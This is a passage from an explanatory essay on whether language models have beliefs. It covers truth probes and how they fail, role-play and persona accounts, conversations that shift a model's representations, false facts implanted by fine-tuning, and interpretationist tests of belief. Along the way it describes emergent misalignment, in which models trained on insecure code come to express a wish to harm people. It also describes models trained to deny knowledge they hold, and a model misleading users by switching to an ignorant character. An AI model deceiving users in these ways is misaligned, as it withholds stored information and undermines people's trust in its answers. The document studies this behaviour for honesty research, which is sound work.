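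The result for GPT-J is the most relevant to imitation, because this model had only been trained to predict the next token. Its own answers were right 56.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the label-free probe and 78.1% for the labelled probe. So GPT-J's activations contained more information about the right answers than its replies did. Some of the labelled probe's advantage may have come from learning the task itself, for example by using positive language in reviews as a cue.

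Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models' accuracy held up well. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of the probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA may have represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, or the added text may have lowered its score just by being unusual, as Burns and colleagues concede. Correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, which weakens the first explanation.

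### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is not specific to truth. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, with $h = 1$ for yes and $h = 0$ for no. Suppose a probe sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

$$L = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \left[\min(h, 1-h)\right]^2 = 0,$$

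which is the lowest possible loss. The proof shows that these probes exist, but not that training would find one. A linear probe can only find a feature that the model's activations make easy to read, so the objection depends on which features are prominent in practice.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this mainly on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. They then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. The researchers point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's verdict matched the word in the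 answer, which would give the same result as detecting her opinion.

In a subtler version, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion of the text being classified. It showed her classifying other texts correctly, except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the label-free probes predicted Alice's answer, though they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods that grouped the activations without labels mostly predicted the right answer.

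Farquhar and colleagues dispute Burns's suggestion that few features in a model would behave like truth, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and superstitious people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. If so, the better a model is at imitating people, the more rivals to its own view a search based on consistency will find. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

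### Labelled statements and the word "not"

Other researchers used labels despite the risks. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that the probe could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. The same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler method. They took the difference between a model's average activations for true statements and for false ones, which gives a truth direction.

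Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the first method on a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30B. The probes were 69% to 97% accurate, depending on the topic and the layer. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

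A score of 37% is too low to come from guessing. The probes tended to label negated falsehoods false and negated truths true, as though "not" weren't there. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18%, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. One explanation is that they were detecting whether the earth, the sun and orbiting usually appear together in text, which a model has to represent to predict text.

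Reversing the probe's answers would raise the 37% to 63%, but it wouldn't make the reversed answers the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. His nephew could forecast prices very well by reversing what the uncle says. The forecasts would depend entirely on information from the uncle, but they wouldn't be his views, and he wouldn't use them when buying shares.

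The label-free method did no better, scoring between 50% and 57% on pairs of simple statements and their negations. In the model's last layer, the probe gave the plain statements an average of 0.97 and the negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each group were true. The probe had mainly learned to detect negation, despite the step meant to prevent this.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that coherence can't single out truth, because "true and commonly believed" would satisfy it too. That isn't quite right for the pairs the method uses. For example, the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is false, and its negation is true but not commonly believed, so neither is both true and commonly believed. A probe for that combined property would score both at 0, making its consistency term 1. But "commonly believed" alone easily passes the test, because people who accept a claim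 generally reject its negation. The logical test therefore removes some rivals to truth but leaves common belief, the rival that would be most useful for an imitator to represent.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to the models instead of the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using increasingly capable Meta models. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. When the researchers replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, the probes scored close to chance, so the probes weren't creating the truth direction.

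Llama-3.1-70B succeeded on five topics before it was trained to follow instructions, which suggests that large-scale imitation can produce a fairly coherent marker. The bar for success was low, though. Bao and colleagues count a probe as successful if it has a better than even chance of ranking a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. They also trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". With Llama-3.1-8B, these probes beat chance on every topic, though they did noticeably worse with "or" on three of the six. Larger models probably also represent common opinion more coherently, so better handling of negation doesn't show whether the probes detect truth or common opinion.

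### Whether there is one marker for truth

Most of these methods assume that a statement lies somewhere on a single line from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no information either way. We label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false because we can look at a map. A model that had never seen the name Bissau would have no reason to call the statement true or false, so a probe trained on our labels would pick up something that we know and the model doesn't.

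To simulate missing knowledge, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They added these to true and false statements about real cities, medicines and words, and tested 16 models with between about 3 and 14 billion parameters. Two-way probes often confidently classified statements about the invented cities as true or false, even though the researchers had given the probes a way to abstain. Their own probe has separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither", and uses every token in the statement instead of only the last one. It was more accurate and generalized better across the three subjects. Its "true" and "false" directions were not opposites, so they did not lie on a single line.

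Shifting the activations along the new "true" direction raised the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random one. The effect was about 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for Marks and Tegmark's difference of averages. So the models use at least some of the information the probe detects. The "neither" direction is harder to interpret because a probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar names such as "Staakess" and "Marbate". If the direction does mark missing knowledge, it would be relevant to Fisher's story about John Major, where every name was familiar. A probe might have shown whether ChatGPT's network treated the pond incident as a known event or one it had no information about.

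Other work casts doubt on whether a single marker of truth covers every kind of question. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, cites two papers from 2025. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports that the separation between true and false statements can weaken as the statements become less like those the probe was trained on. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports that the directions depend on the task. Orthogonal directions are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change a statement's score on the other. Bao and colleagues found more transfer, with probes that carried over from simple statements to exam and trivia questions. Lu also describes newer evidence that some truth directions are widely shared and others are specific to one kind of question.

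By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the probes do best on accuracy, at least for simple, settled facts. Coherence was poor in older models but has improved in more capable ones. Uniformity is still the weakest of the three.

### What a model's own activations add

Some studies probe a model's activations on a question before it answers, to predict whether the answer will be right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether such predictions show that the model has private information about its own knowledge. They tried to predict one model's success from another model's activations. If that works as well as using the model's own activations, the probe hasn't found anything private. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

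On the full sets, another model's activations were about as useful as the model's own for all three models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions. An obscure actor's name is hard for any of them, and a probe can learn which questions are hard without reading what a particular model has stored.

Ashuach and colleagues then kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations now gave the better prediction in all nine factual comparisons, but the advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best alternative's score and a perfect one. They still gave no advantage in mathematics.

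The consensus in the paper's title is among models, not people. Models learn from much the same text, so they probably share information about how often people write about a subject. When the researchers reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their predictive power, which suggests that the probes mostly detected familiar topics. A probe could use this familiarity to predict which questions models will find hard without detecting what any particular model believes. The remaining 5% or so is better evidence of something specific to one model.

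Ashuach and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that when a model recalls a wrong fact, its activations look the same as when it recalls a right one. This makes falsehoods harder to detect, but we should expect it if the model has false beliefs. The man who grew up with one encyclopedia would recall the wrong height of his mountain the same way he recalls the right height of another.

### Truth against the model's own verdict

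The July 2026 paper by Lu bears most directly on whether probes detect the truth or the model's own view. The two usually agree, so a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones could be detecting either. Lu looked for cases where they differ.

Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each of a set of mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times. For every question that produced both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model about both, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept the question only if both verdicts were clear, meaning that the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. In one example, a model answered that 14 × 14 is 197, when it is 196, and then gave "Yes" a probability of 0.86.

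The activations came from the end of each answer, before the model was asked for a verdict. Lu computed a truth direction from right and wrong answers in one subject and used it to rank answers in the other. The key comparison is between wrong answers the model accepted and right answers it rejected. The direction should rank the right answers higher if it tracks truth, and the wrong ones higher if it tracks the model's verdict.

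The probes followed the verdict. In all eight combinations of model and subject, they were more likely than not to rank an accepted wrong answer above a rejected right one, with probabilities between 0.57 and 0.87. Their training labels recorded only whether answers were right and gave no information about the verdicts.

Lu then separated the two influences by finding a direction for each. The verdict direction came from comparing accepted with rejected answers that were equally correct, and the correctness direction came from comparing right with wrong answers that had received the same verdict. When Lu applied them to the other subject, the verdict direction ranked the disputed answers by verdict with scores between 0.57 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. The correctness direction should have ranked them by truth, but it scored between 0.17 and 0.44. The same pattern appeared on two tests,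 including TruthfulQA, that Lu had not used to find the directions.

Something in the models may still track truth despite these scores, because Lu selected answers about which the models were confidently wrong. If we kept only the questions on which a historian was sure of a mistaken answer, whatever in her brain tracks historical truth would point the wrong way every time, even if she were right about almost everything else. The correctness direction may have done worse than chance because, even among the answers a model accepts, it accepts the right ones a little more firmly than the wrong ones. In that case, holding a yes-or-no verdict fixed would not remove its influence entirely.

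Lu's result is more encouraging for honesty than it first appears, because checking honesty requires a probe that detects what the model takes to be true, even when the model is mistaken. But Lu measures the model's view by its answer to a further question, and a human simulator asked whether an answer is correct would predict what a person would say. A probe that only predicts the model's next reply can't show that the reply is insincere. Lu also notes that the direction may reflect a commitment to the answer already given as well as a check on whether it is right.

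*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* provides some evidence that probes can do more than predict replies. It trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. When a model gave a wrong answer, linear probes usually gave the right one, especially in the middle layers. But the same models had to answer correctly when Bob was absent, so they might have produced Bob's mistakes by working out the right answer and then changing it. The probes could have been reading a step in that calculation.

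### Adding popular belief to the test

None of these experiments measures what people commonly believe separately from what is true and what the model accepts. Lu's use of TruthfulQA comes close, but when a model accepts one of that test's popular misconceptions, its verdict matches popular opinion, so a probe that tracks the verdict may be tracking popular opinion instead.

A better experiment would vary all three. The table gives four true claims, with verdicts from an imaginary model, and shows how each kind of probe should classify them:

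| True claim | Model's verdict | Most people | Truth probe | Verdict probe | Popular-belief probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | Accepts | Believe it | True | True | True |
| A day on Mercury lasts longer than its year | Accepts | Doubt it | True | True | False |
| "DEEPSEEK" contains one D | Rejects | Believe it | True | False | True |
| Cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis | Rejects | Doubt it | True | False | False |

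The researchers would train the probe only on claims like the one about cats, where everything agrees, and test it on the others. They would need to include false claims, and negated claims of every kind, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "not". They should survey people to find out what they believe, since how often a belief is written down isn't proportional to how many people hold it. For a model with published training data, such as OLMo3, they could also count how often the text asserts each claim, to separate popular belief from repetition.

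The test wouldn't need to be very large. With 200 claims on which popular belief is wrong, a probe that favoured neither truth nor popular belief would score within about 7 percentage points of 50% in 95 tests out of 100. A probe that tracked only popular belief would score close to zero.

The hardest part is measuring the model's verdict. A reply to "Is this true?" could come from a human simulator, so the researchers should also set tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it, such as planning a timetable for a base on Mercury. They could then shift the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the timetable changes. If the reply and the timetable disagreed, the researchers would learn something from which one the probe matched. If the shift changed only the reply, the probe would have found a state that affects little beyond what the model says about Mercury.

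As models improve, it will become harder to find claims like the one about "DEEPSEEK", which people correctly accept and the model rejects. The model's verdicts will then match the truth on nearly everything people can check. The remaining mismatches will increasingly be on questions that people get wrong or have no answer to, as with the owners watching the video of their vault.

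## What models represent as true while playing a character

A language model that normally answers that the Earth orbits the Sun will answer that the Sun orbits the Earth when asked to play Aristotle. Nobody would call this lying, just as nobody calls an actor a liar for claiming to be the Prince of Denmark. But the actor has views of his own. A model trained by imitation learned from millions of writers who disagreed with one another, so it isn't obvious that it has any views apart from those of the characters it plays. If it has none, a probe that seems to detect the model's view may only be detecting the view of whichever character the model is playing.

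### The role-play view

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that there is nothing beneath the characters a language model plays. They write mainly about base models, which have had only imitation training. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by putting a short script before the user's first message, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model then continues the script in the assistant's part, so it is playing a character from its first word. If the conversation becomes strange, it will play a different character.

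Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot that keeps no private notes only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without ever choosing an object. If you give up and ask what the object was, it might say a teapot. If you regenerate that reply, it might say a kettle, which fits the earlier answers equally well. They think the chatbot hasn't settled on a single character either, since many characters fit the conversation so far and each reply rules some of them out.

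People say false things because they are mistaken, lying, or making things up. On the role-play view, a chatbot literally does only the last of these, but it can play a character who does any of them. If a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and it says that France are the champions, it is playing a well-informed person from 2018. Shanahan and colleagues suggest telling the cases apart by generating the answer many times. The model should keep answering "France", but an invented answer will vary, as one would expect of the story about John Major's pond.

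A deceptive character's answer may be just as steady, but it should change with the audience. In one example, a chatbot plays a crooked car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so an investigator who plays both buyers will catch him.

The game of twenty questions shows that the model chose no object, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a view about the capital of France. It answers "Paris" however often you regenerate the answer. A well-informed character can say "Paris" only if the network has stored the fact, and Shanahan and colleagues allow for this when they attribute false answers given in good faith to incorrect information in the model's weights. So the characters draw on a common store of information. It is still an open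 question whether anything in that store marks a claim as true or false regardless of who is speaking. Shanahan and colleagues also say it is unclear how well their view fits models trained with reinforcement learning.

### The assistant as one character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, extends the idea to finished chatbots. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. To continue a story in which David gives his ex-colleague Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself, the model, like an author, has to represent what each of them wants and knows.

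Their main evidence is the odd way models generalise. When developers train a model to write insecure code, its output also starts to express a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain that the training changes how the model represents the Assistant, because someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways. The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, since writing it is then just following instructions. Marks and colleagues also cite *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which found a direction in activation space that separates the default assistant from other characters. This direction already existed before post-training, when it seems to have represented helpful, professional people.

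If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not know any better. Marks and colleagues add that the line may serve some other purpose, such as a coded message. If a model is like an author and the Assistant is its character, either could have knowledge. Marks and colleagues are happy to talk about the Assistant's beliefs but warier of giving beliefs to the underlying model, and they don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the *user's* side of a conversation in which a coin toss would decide between a pleasant task and a repugnant one. It made the coin come up for the pleasant task 88% of the time and for the repugnant one 1% of the time. The base model was roughly even over many versions of the test, so the Assistant's preferences evidently also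 affected what the model wrote for the user.

In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation, and that these entities have "quasi-beliefs". According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whatever is going on inside it. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of your flat has them.

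If each conversation is a separate entity, a model that plays Darwin in one conversation and answers as itself in another doesn't contradict itself. Congdon objects that a single instruction to act as a villain immediately reverses the model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about a context than a state of mind. But the instruction may reverse only what the model says. An interpreter who also watched how the villain reacted to a challenge, or looked at the model's activations, might reach a different conclusion about what it quasi-believed.

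### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black did both in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they had a language model write 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They also collected 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false today, any difference between them should come from the character.

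They brought about the characters, or the change they compared them with, in five ways:

1. A prompt told the model who it was, when it lived and what it couldn't know.
2. Up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life appeared before the conversation, without the person's name.
3. Fine-tuning taught the model to copy 300 answers written in character.
4. Character training started from a short description of the person's outlook. It trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the description over its own ordinary answers, and then to copy the character's reflections on himself.
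5. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment and no historical character.

A probe trained on simple true and false statements gave each claim a raw score $s$. Where the researchers compared the three kinds of training, they put these scores on a common scale,

$$\text{truth score} = \frac{s-m_F}{m_T-m_F},$$

where $m_F$ and $m_T$ are the average raw scores of known falsehoods and known truths. If those averages were −4 and 4, a claim with a raw score of −1 would have a truth score of 3/8, or about 0.38.

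The researchers then tested how firmly the model held each falsehood. They put the claim in its mouth, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it stood its ground. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Rise in truth score of falsehoods | Defended them when challenged | Reasoned from them |
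|---|---|---|---|
| Copying in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows are about beliefs from the character's era. The 0.28 in the last row is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the percentages beside it cover thirteen kinds of falsehood.

Training the model to copy 300 answers made it identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but hardly changed how the probe scored the era's errors. After training, those errors scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements already accepted at the time. When challenged, the model often gave up the false claim while staying in character. For example, it still spoke as Darwin but stopped insisting that the aether existed. The same models defended true statements from the era 65% of the time and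 falsehoods the era would have rejected 0.5% of the time, which suggests that they weren't giving up the era's errors merely out of politeness. The two methods that didn't change the weights produced even less resistance.

Playing a character did affect the raw scores. When a prompt set up the role, they fell for every kind of statement, including true ones, but they fell only about half as much for the era's beliefs as for falsehoods that people of the era would have rejected. Some of this may have little to do with the character. The 32 biographical facts had a similar effect, and more than a third of that effect remained when Sturgeon and colleagues replaced them with ordinary encyclopedia facts.

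They also trained a second probe to tell the two sets of falsehoods apart. It was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. So the activations seem to represent what a Victorian would have believed separately from what is true, though the second probe may have partly learned differences in wording, since the two sets came from different instructions. This is some evidence against the worry that truth probes only detect what people believe. But it covers only past beliefs, and errors that are popular today are a harder case.

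The paper describes the 0.12 figure for character training in two different ways, as the rise in the truth score of the era's beliefs and as the amount by which those beliefs gained on the falsehoods the era would have rejected. The figure also comes from an earlier layer than the 0.28. At the later layer, the gain was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the altered model, but 0.04 with the original probe. Further checks suggest that most of this discrepancy comes from how the scale was set. Character training also made the model deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often. Copying in-character answers doesn't seem to have a similar effect on what the model represents as true.

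The model trained on bad medical advice is the hardest to interpret. It defended falsehoods more often than truths (56% against 35%), even on neutral subjects where its truth scores had barely moved. Defending a claim is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that a model believes it. Some of the claims whose scores rose most, such as that Stalin was a great leader, are as much value judgements as statements of fact. But scores for flat denials of the Holocaust rose just as much, and rose even further with the original probe.

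Copying in-character answers and copying bad medical advice both count here as imitation training, but only the bad advice changed the truth scores much. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. With 7,049 examples each, a model trained to be Ada Lovelace defended 3% of her era's errors, while the one trained on bad advice defended 46% of its falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the model already contains characters like Darwin and Lovelace, which training only has to select, whereas the bad advice alters the model's outlook. Whatever the reason, an imitator's internal states don't simply follow whatever it has most recently learned to say.

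### Conversations that turn the answers round

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked with Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, and asked it yes-or-no questions. For each question they supplied both possible answers in turn and read the activations as the model processed the word "Yes" or "No". A probe gave the factual answer $a^+$ a score of $\phi(q,a^+)$ and the wrong answer $a^-$ a score of $\phi(q,a^-)$. They then added up the differences over all the questions:

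$$\text{margin}=\sum_q\left[\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-)\right].$$

For example, if the possible answers to "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" score 3 for "No" and −2 for "Yes", the question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means the probe scores the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

Their first probe failed when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The margin became negative even for basic science. The probe had apparently learned which answer was appropriate to give. They then trained a new one on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, to find a direction that still separated true answers from false ones when the expected answer changed.

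They then replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed positive for general science but became negative for the topic of each conversation. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
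|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

(The researchers count it as factual for Gemma to deny having conscious experience, which some philosophers would dispute, so the chakras are the clearer case.)

In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the scores swing back and forth as each one speaks. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than a deeper change in what the model knows or believes. It is also a problem for the idea that each conversation has its own set of quasi-beliefs, since this one contains two opposed sets. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the scores, perhaps because it was plainly fiction. When a user told the chakra enthusiast that it was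 under evaluation and should review its replies, the scores returned much of the way to their earlier values.

Recovery was possible because the conversation never changed the model's weights. Similarly, a man might talk himself into a view over lunch and drop it by supper. We would normally say that he believed it for an hour or two, but we might hesitate if he switched sides every time it was his turn to speak.

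### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The Darwin and Gemma results agree on matters that weren't under discussion. Most of Darwin's 120 errors had not come up before the researchers scored them, and Gemma's response to general science claims also held steady. But Gemma's response did change for claims that its character had just spent several turns defending. The prompts that set up Darwin contained no such argument, and they made the pretence explicit at the start, much as the request for a story did.

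The measures also differ. On the scale where falsehoods average −4 and truths average 4, the right answer about chakras might score 0.5 and the wrong one −0.5. If a conversation swapped the two scores, the margin would go from 1 to −1, a complete reversal, but the wrong answer's truth score would rise only from 0.44 to 0.56. Character training moved the truth scores of beliefs from Darwin's era by about as much, which Sturgeon and colleagues describe as an intermediate effect. They scored each of those beliefs alone, not against its denial, so a reversal of this kind wouldn't have stood out.

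Where each team read the activations may also matter. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's own "Yes" or "No", where one would expect them to reflect which answer suits the character. Including opposite day in the training guards against a model that reverses everything, but not against a character with particular views about chakras. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations at the end of a user's statement. Their results changed little when they put the statement in the model's turn instead, but even then it wasn't the answer to a question. The teams also used different models, and within the Gemma family the effect was much weaker in the smallest version.

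To separate most of these explanations, researchers could have a model playing Darwin argue for the aether over ten turns. They could then use both measures to score the aether and another error of the period that Darwin hadn't mentioned. If only the aether's score reversed, and it did so on both measures, arguing for the aether would be the cause. If the score reversed only at the model's own "Yes" or "No", the probe would probably be detecting what the character was about to say.

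### False facts that training puts in

The effects of training last beyond a single conversation. *Believe It or Not*, a 2025 paper by Stewart Slocum and colleagues, studied how deeply models hold false facts that researchers have deliberately trained into them. Sturgeon and colleagues took from it their test of whether a model stands firm when challenged. They summarise its results as showing that fine-tuning can implant beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, but that beliefs contradicting basic facts about the world remain brittle.

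This makes sense if a claim's stability depends partly on what else the model has stored. A false opening date for a small museum conflicts with almost nothing, and a model that repeated it would be making an honest error. The claim that water boils at 50°C conflicts with much of cookery and engineering, so a question about either could expose it. The errors of Darwin's era are more like the boiling-point claim because modern physics and medicine contradict them in many places. This may be one reason 300 in-character answers had so little effect on how the model represented them.

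### Whether honesty belongs to the assistant

Someone who accepts all this can still object that the question is whether the assistant is honest, not whether Darwin is, and that the assistant is a character with fairly stable views. Developers' rules also focus on the assistant's honesty. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, standards of honesty apply to sincere assertions, and playing a role the user has set up doesn't count as lying. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, also tells the assistant not to lie by default, but users can override that default, which would cover a request for a character who lies.

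The distinction fits Darwin well. The user asked for him and knows that the aether is part of the role, and the truth scores suggest that the model's own view, if it has one, changes little. *The Assistant Axis* reports something similar in the behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B. When prompted to role-play, the model readily takes on a human character, but in one reply to a direct question about whether it was a large language model, it said that it was, and that it was "also an engineer".

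Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character for the model to play, so the constitution helps create the assistant it governs. Training can also undermine that character. If a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential, it could train the model to deny having any information about them or to say that it can't discuss them. Marks and colleagues recommend training it to say that it can't discuss them, because they predict that rewarding the denial would make the assistant more willing to lie in general.

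But the distinction between sincere and performed assertions depends on both sides knowing which is which. After the chakras conversation, Gemma's accuracy on questions about what kind of system it is fell from 90% to 63%. A user who had drifted into that conversation might ask such a question in earnest and get the guru's answer. That answer would be a sincere assertion by the user's standard but part of the performance on the role-play account. The probe wouldn't settle which it was, because the conversation may have shifted the probe's readings too.

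A system can also mislead people without any of its characters lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth when he says he doesn't know who won.

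The user is misled either way, since the network has stored the results and another character could have given them. If honesty belongs only to the character, Bob's answer is not objectionable. But people who ask a chatbot about the Olympics don't care which character replies. They want the information the system has stored, and an honest character can give it to them only if the system doesn't select characters because they are ignorant.

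## Whether one belief explains a model's answers and choices

If a man says the ice on a lake will hold but then walks the long way round, you may doubt that he meant it, because you have inferred what he believes from what he does. Philosophers called interpretationists think there is nothing more to having a belief than acting in ways that the belief would explain. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

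The usual objection is that this view attributes beliefs to too many things. A kettle that switches itself off would believe that the water had boiled. An interpretationist can reply that the kettle does only one thing, which a description of its switch predicts just as well. If the man by the lake believes the ice is thin, that one belief also predicts that he will call back his dog and turn down a bet that the ice will hold. So a good test for a language model is whether a single belief predicts many different answers and choices.

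### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder ran this test on nine language models in three settings. In one, the model read a patient's details from an American health survey and judged whether he had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. Each setting had 500 cases, and for each case the researchers put 16 separate questions to the model:

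| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | How probable is it that he has kidney disease? |
| Choice among five levels | 2 | "Very unlikely" to "Very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should he be screened? |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Screen him if the probability is at least 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 2 points if he has it, lose 1 if he doesn't |
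| Decision with stated costs | 4 | Missing a case costs twice as much as a needless test |

The last three examples are the same problem in different words. A bet that wins $r$ points or loses 1 gains points on average when the probability of winning is above $1/(r+1)$, which is one third when $r$ is 2.

Now suppose a model puts the chance that a player called Jamie is a werewolf at 60%, but declines this bet on it. The bet is worth $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.8$ points on average, so the model seems to have contradicted itself. Smolin and Wilder don't immediately conclude that it has no belief. They treat the belief as a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which each answer reflects only roughly. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is equivalent to

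$$\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})}=\left(\frac{z/(1-z)}{\tau/(1-\tau)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the model's cut-off, the belief at which it is equally likely to answer yes or no, and $\beta$ is a positive number that measures how sharply its choices change around the cut-off. If $z$ is 0.6, $\tau$ is one third and $\beta$ is 2, the right-hand side is $3^2 = 9$, so the model accepts the bet 90% of the time. If the model tends to avoid bets and $\tau$ is 0.75, the right-hand side is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so it accepts only 20% of the time. A model that gives a probability of 60% and usually declines the bet may therefore still have a belief of 60%, along with a high cut-off for betting.

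The formula also limits which answers $z$ can explain, because a higher $z$ must make every "yes" more likely. If a model followed its cut-offs exactly, only 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns of answers to the thirteen decisions could occur. The explanation would be too easy to fit if the link between $z$ and the answers could take any form, because one number could then account for any answers. For example, the digits of 0.1011 could stand for yes, no, yes, yes.

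### How well one number predicts the rest

The researchers used about 80% of the cases to estimate and tune each model's cut-offs and other settings. In the remaining cases, they inferred $z$ from the three reports of probability and predicted all thirteen decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the reports.

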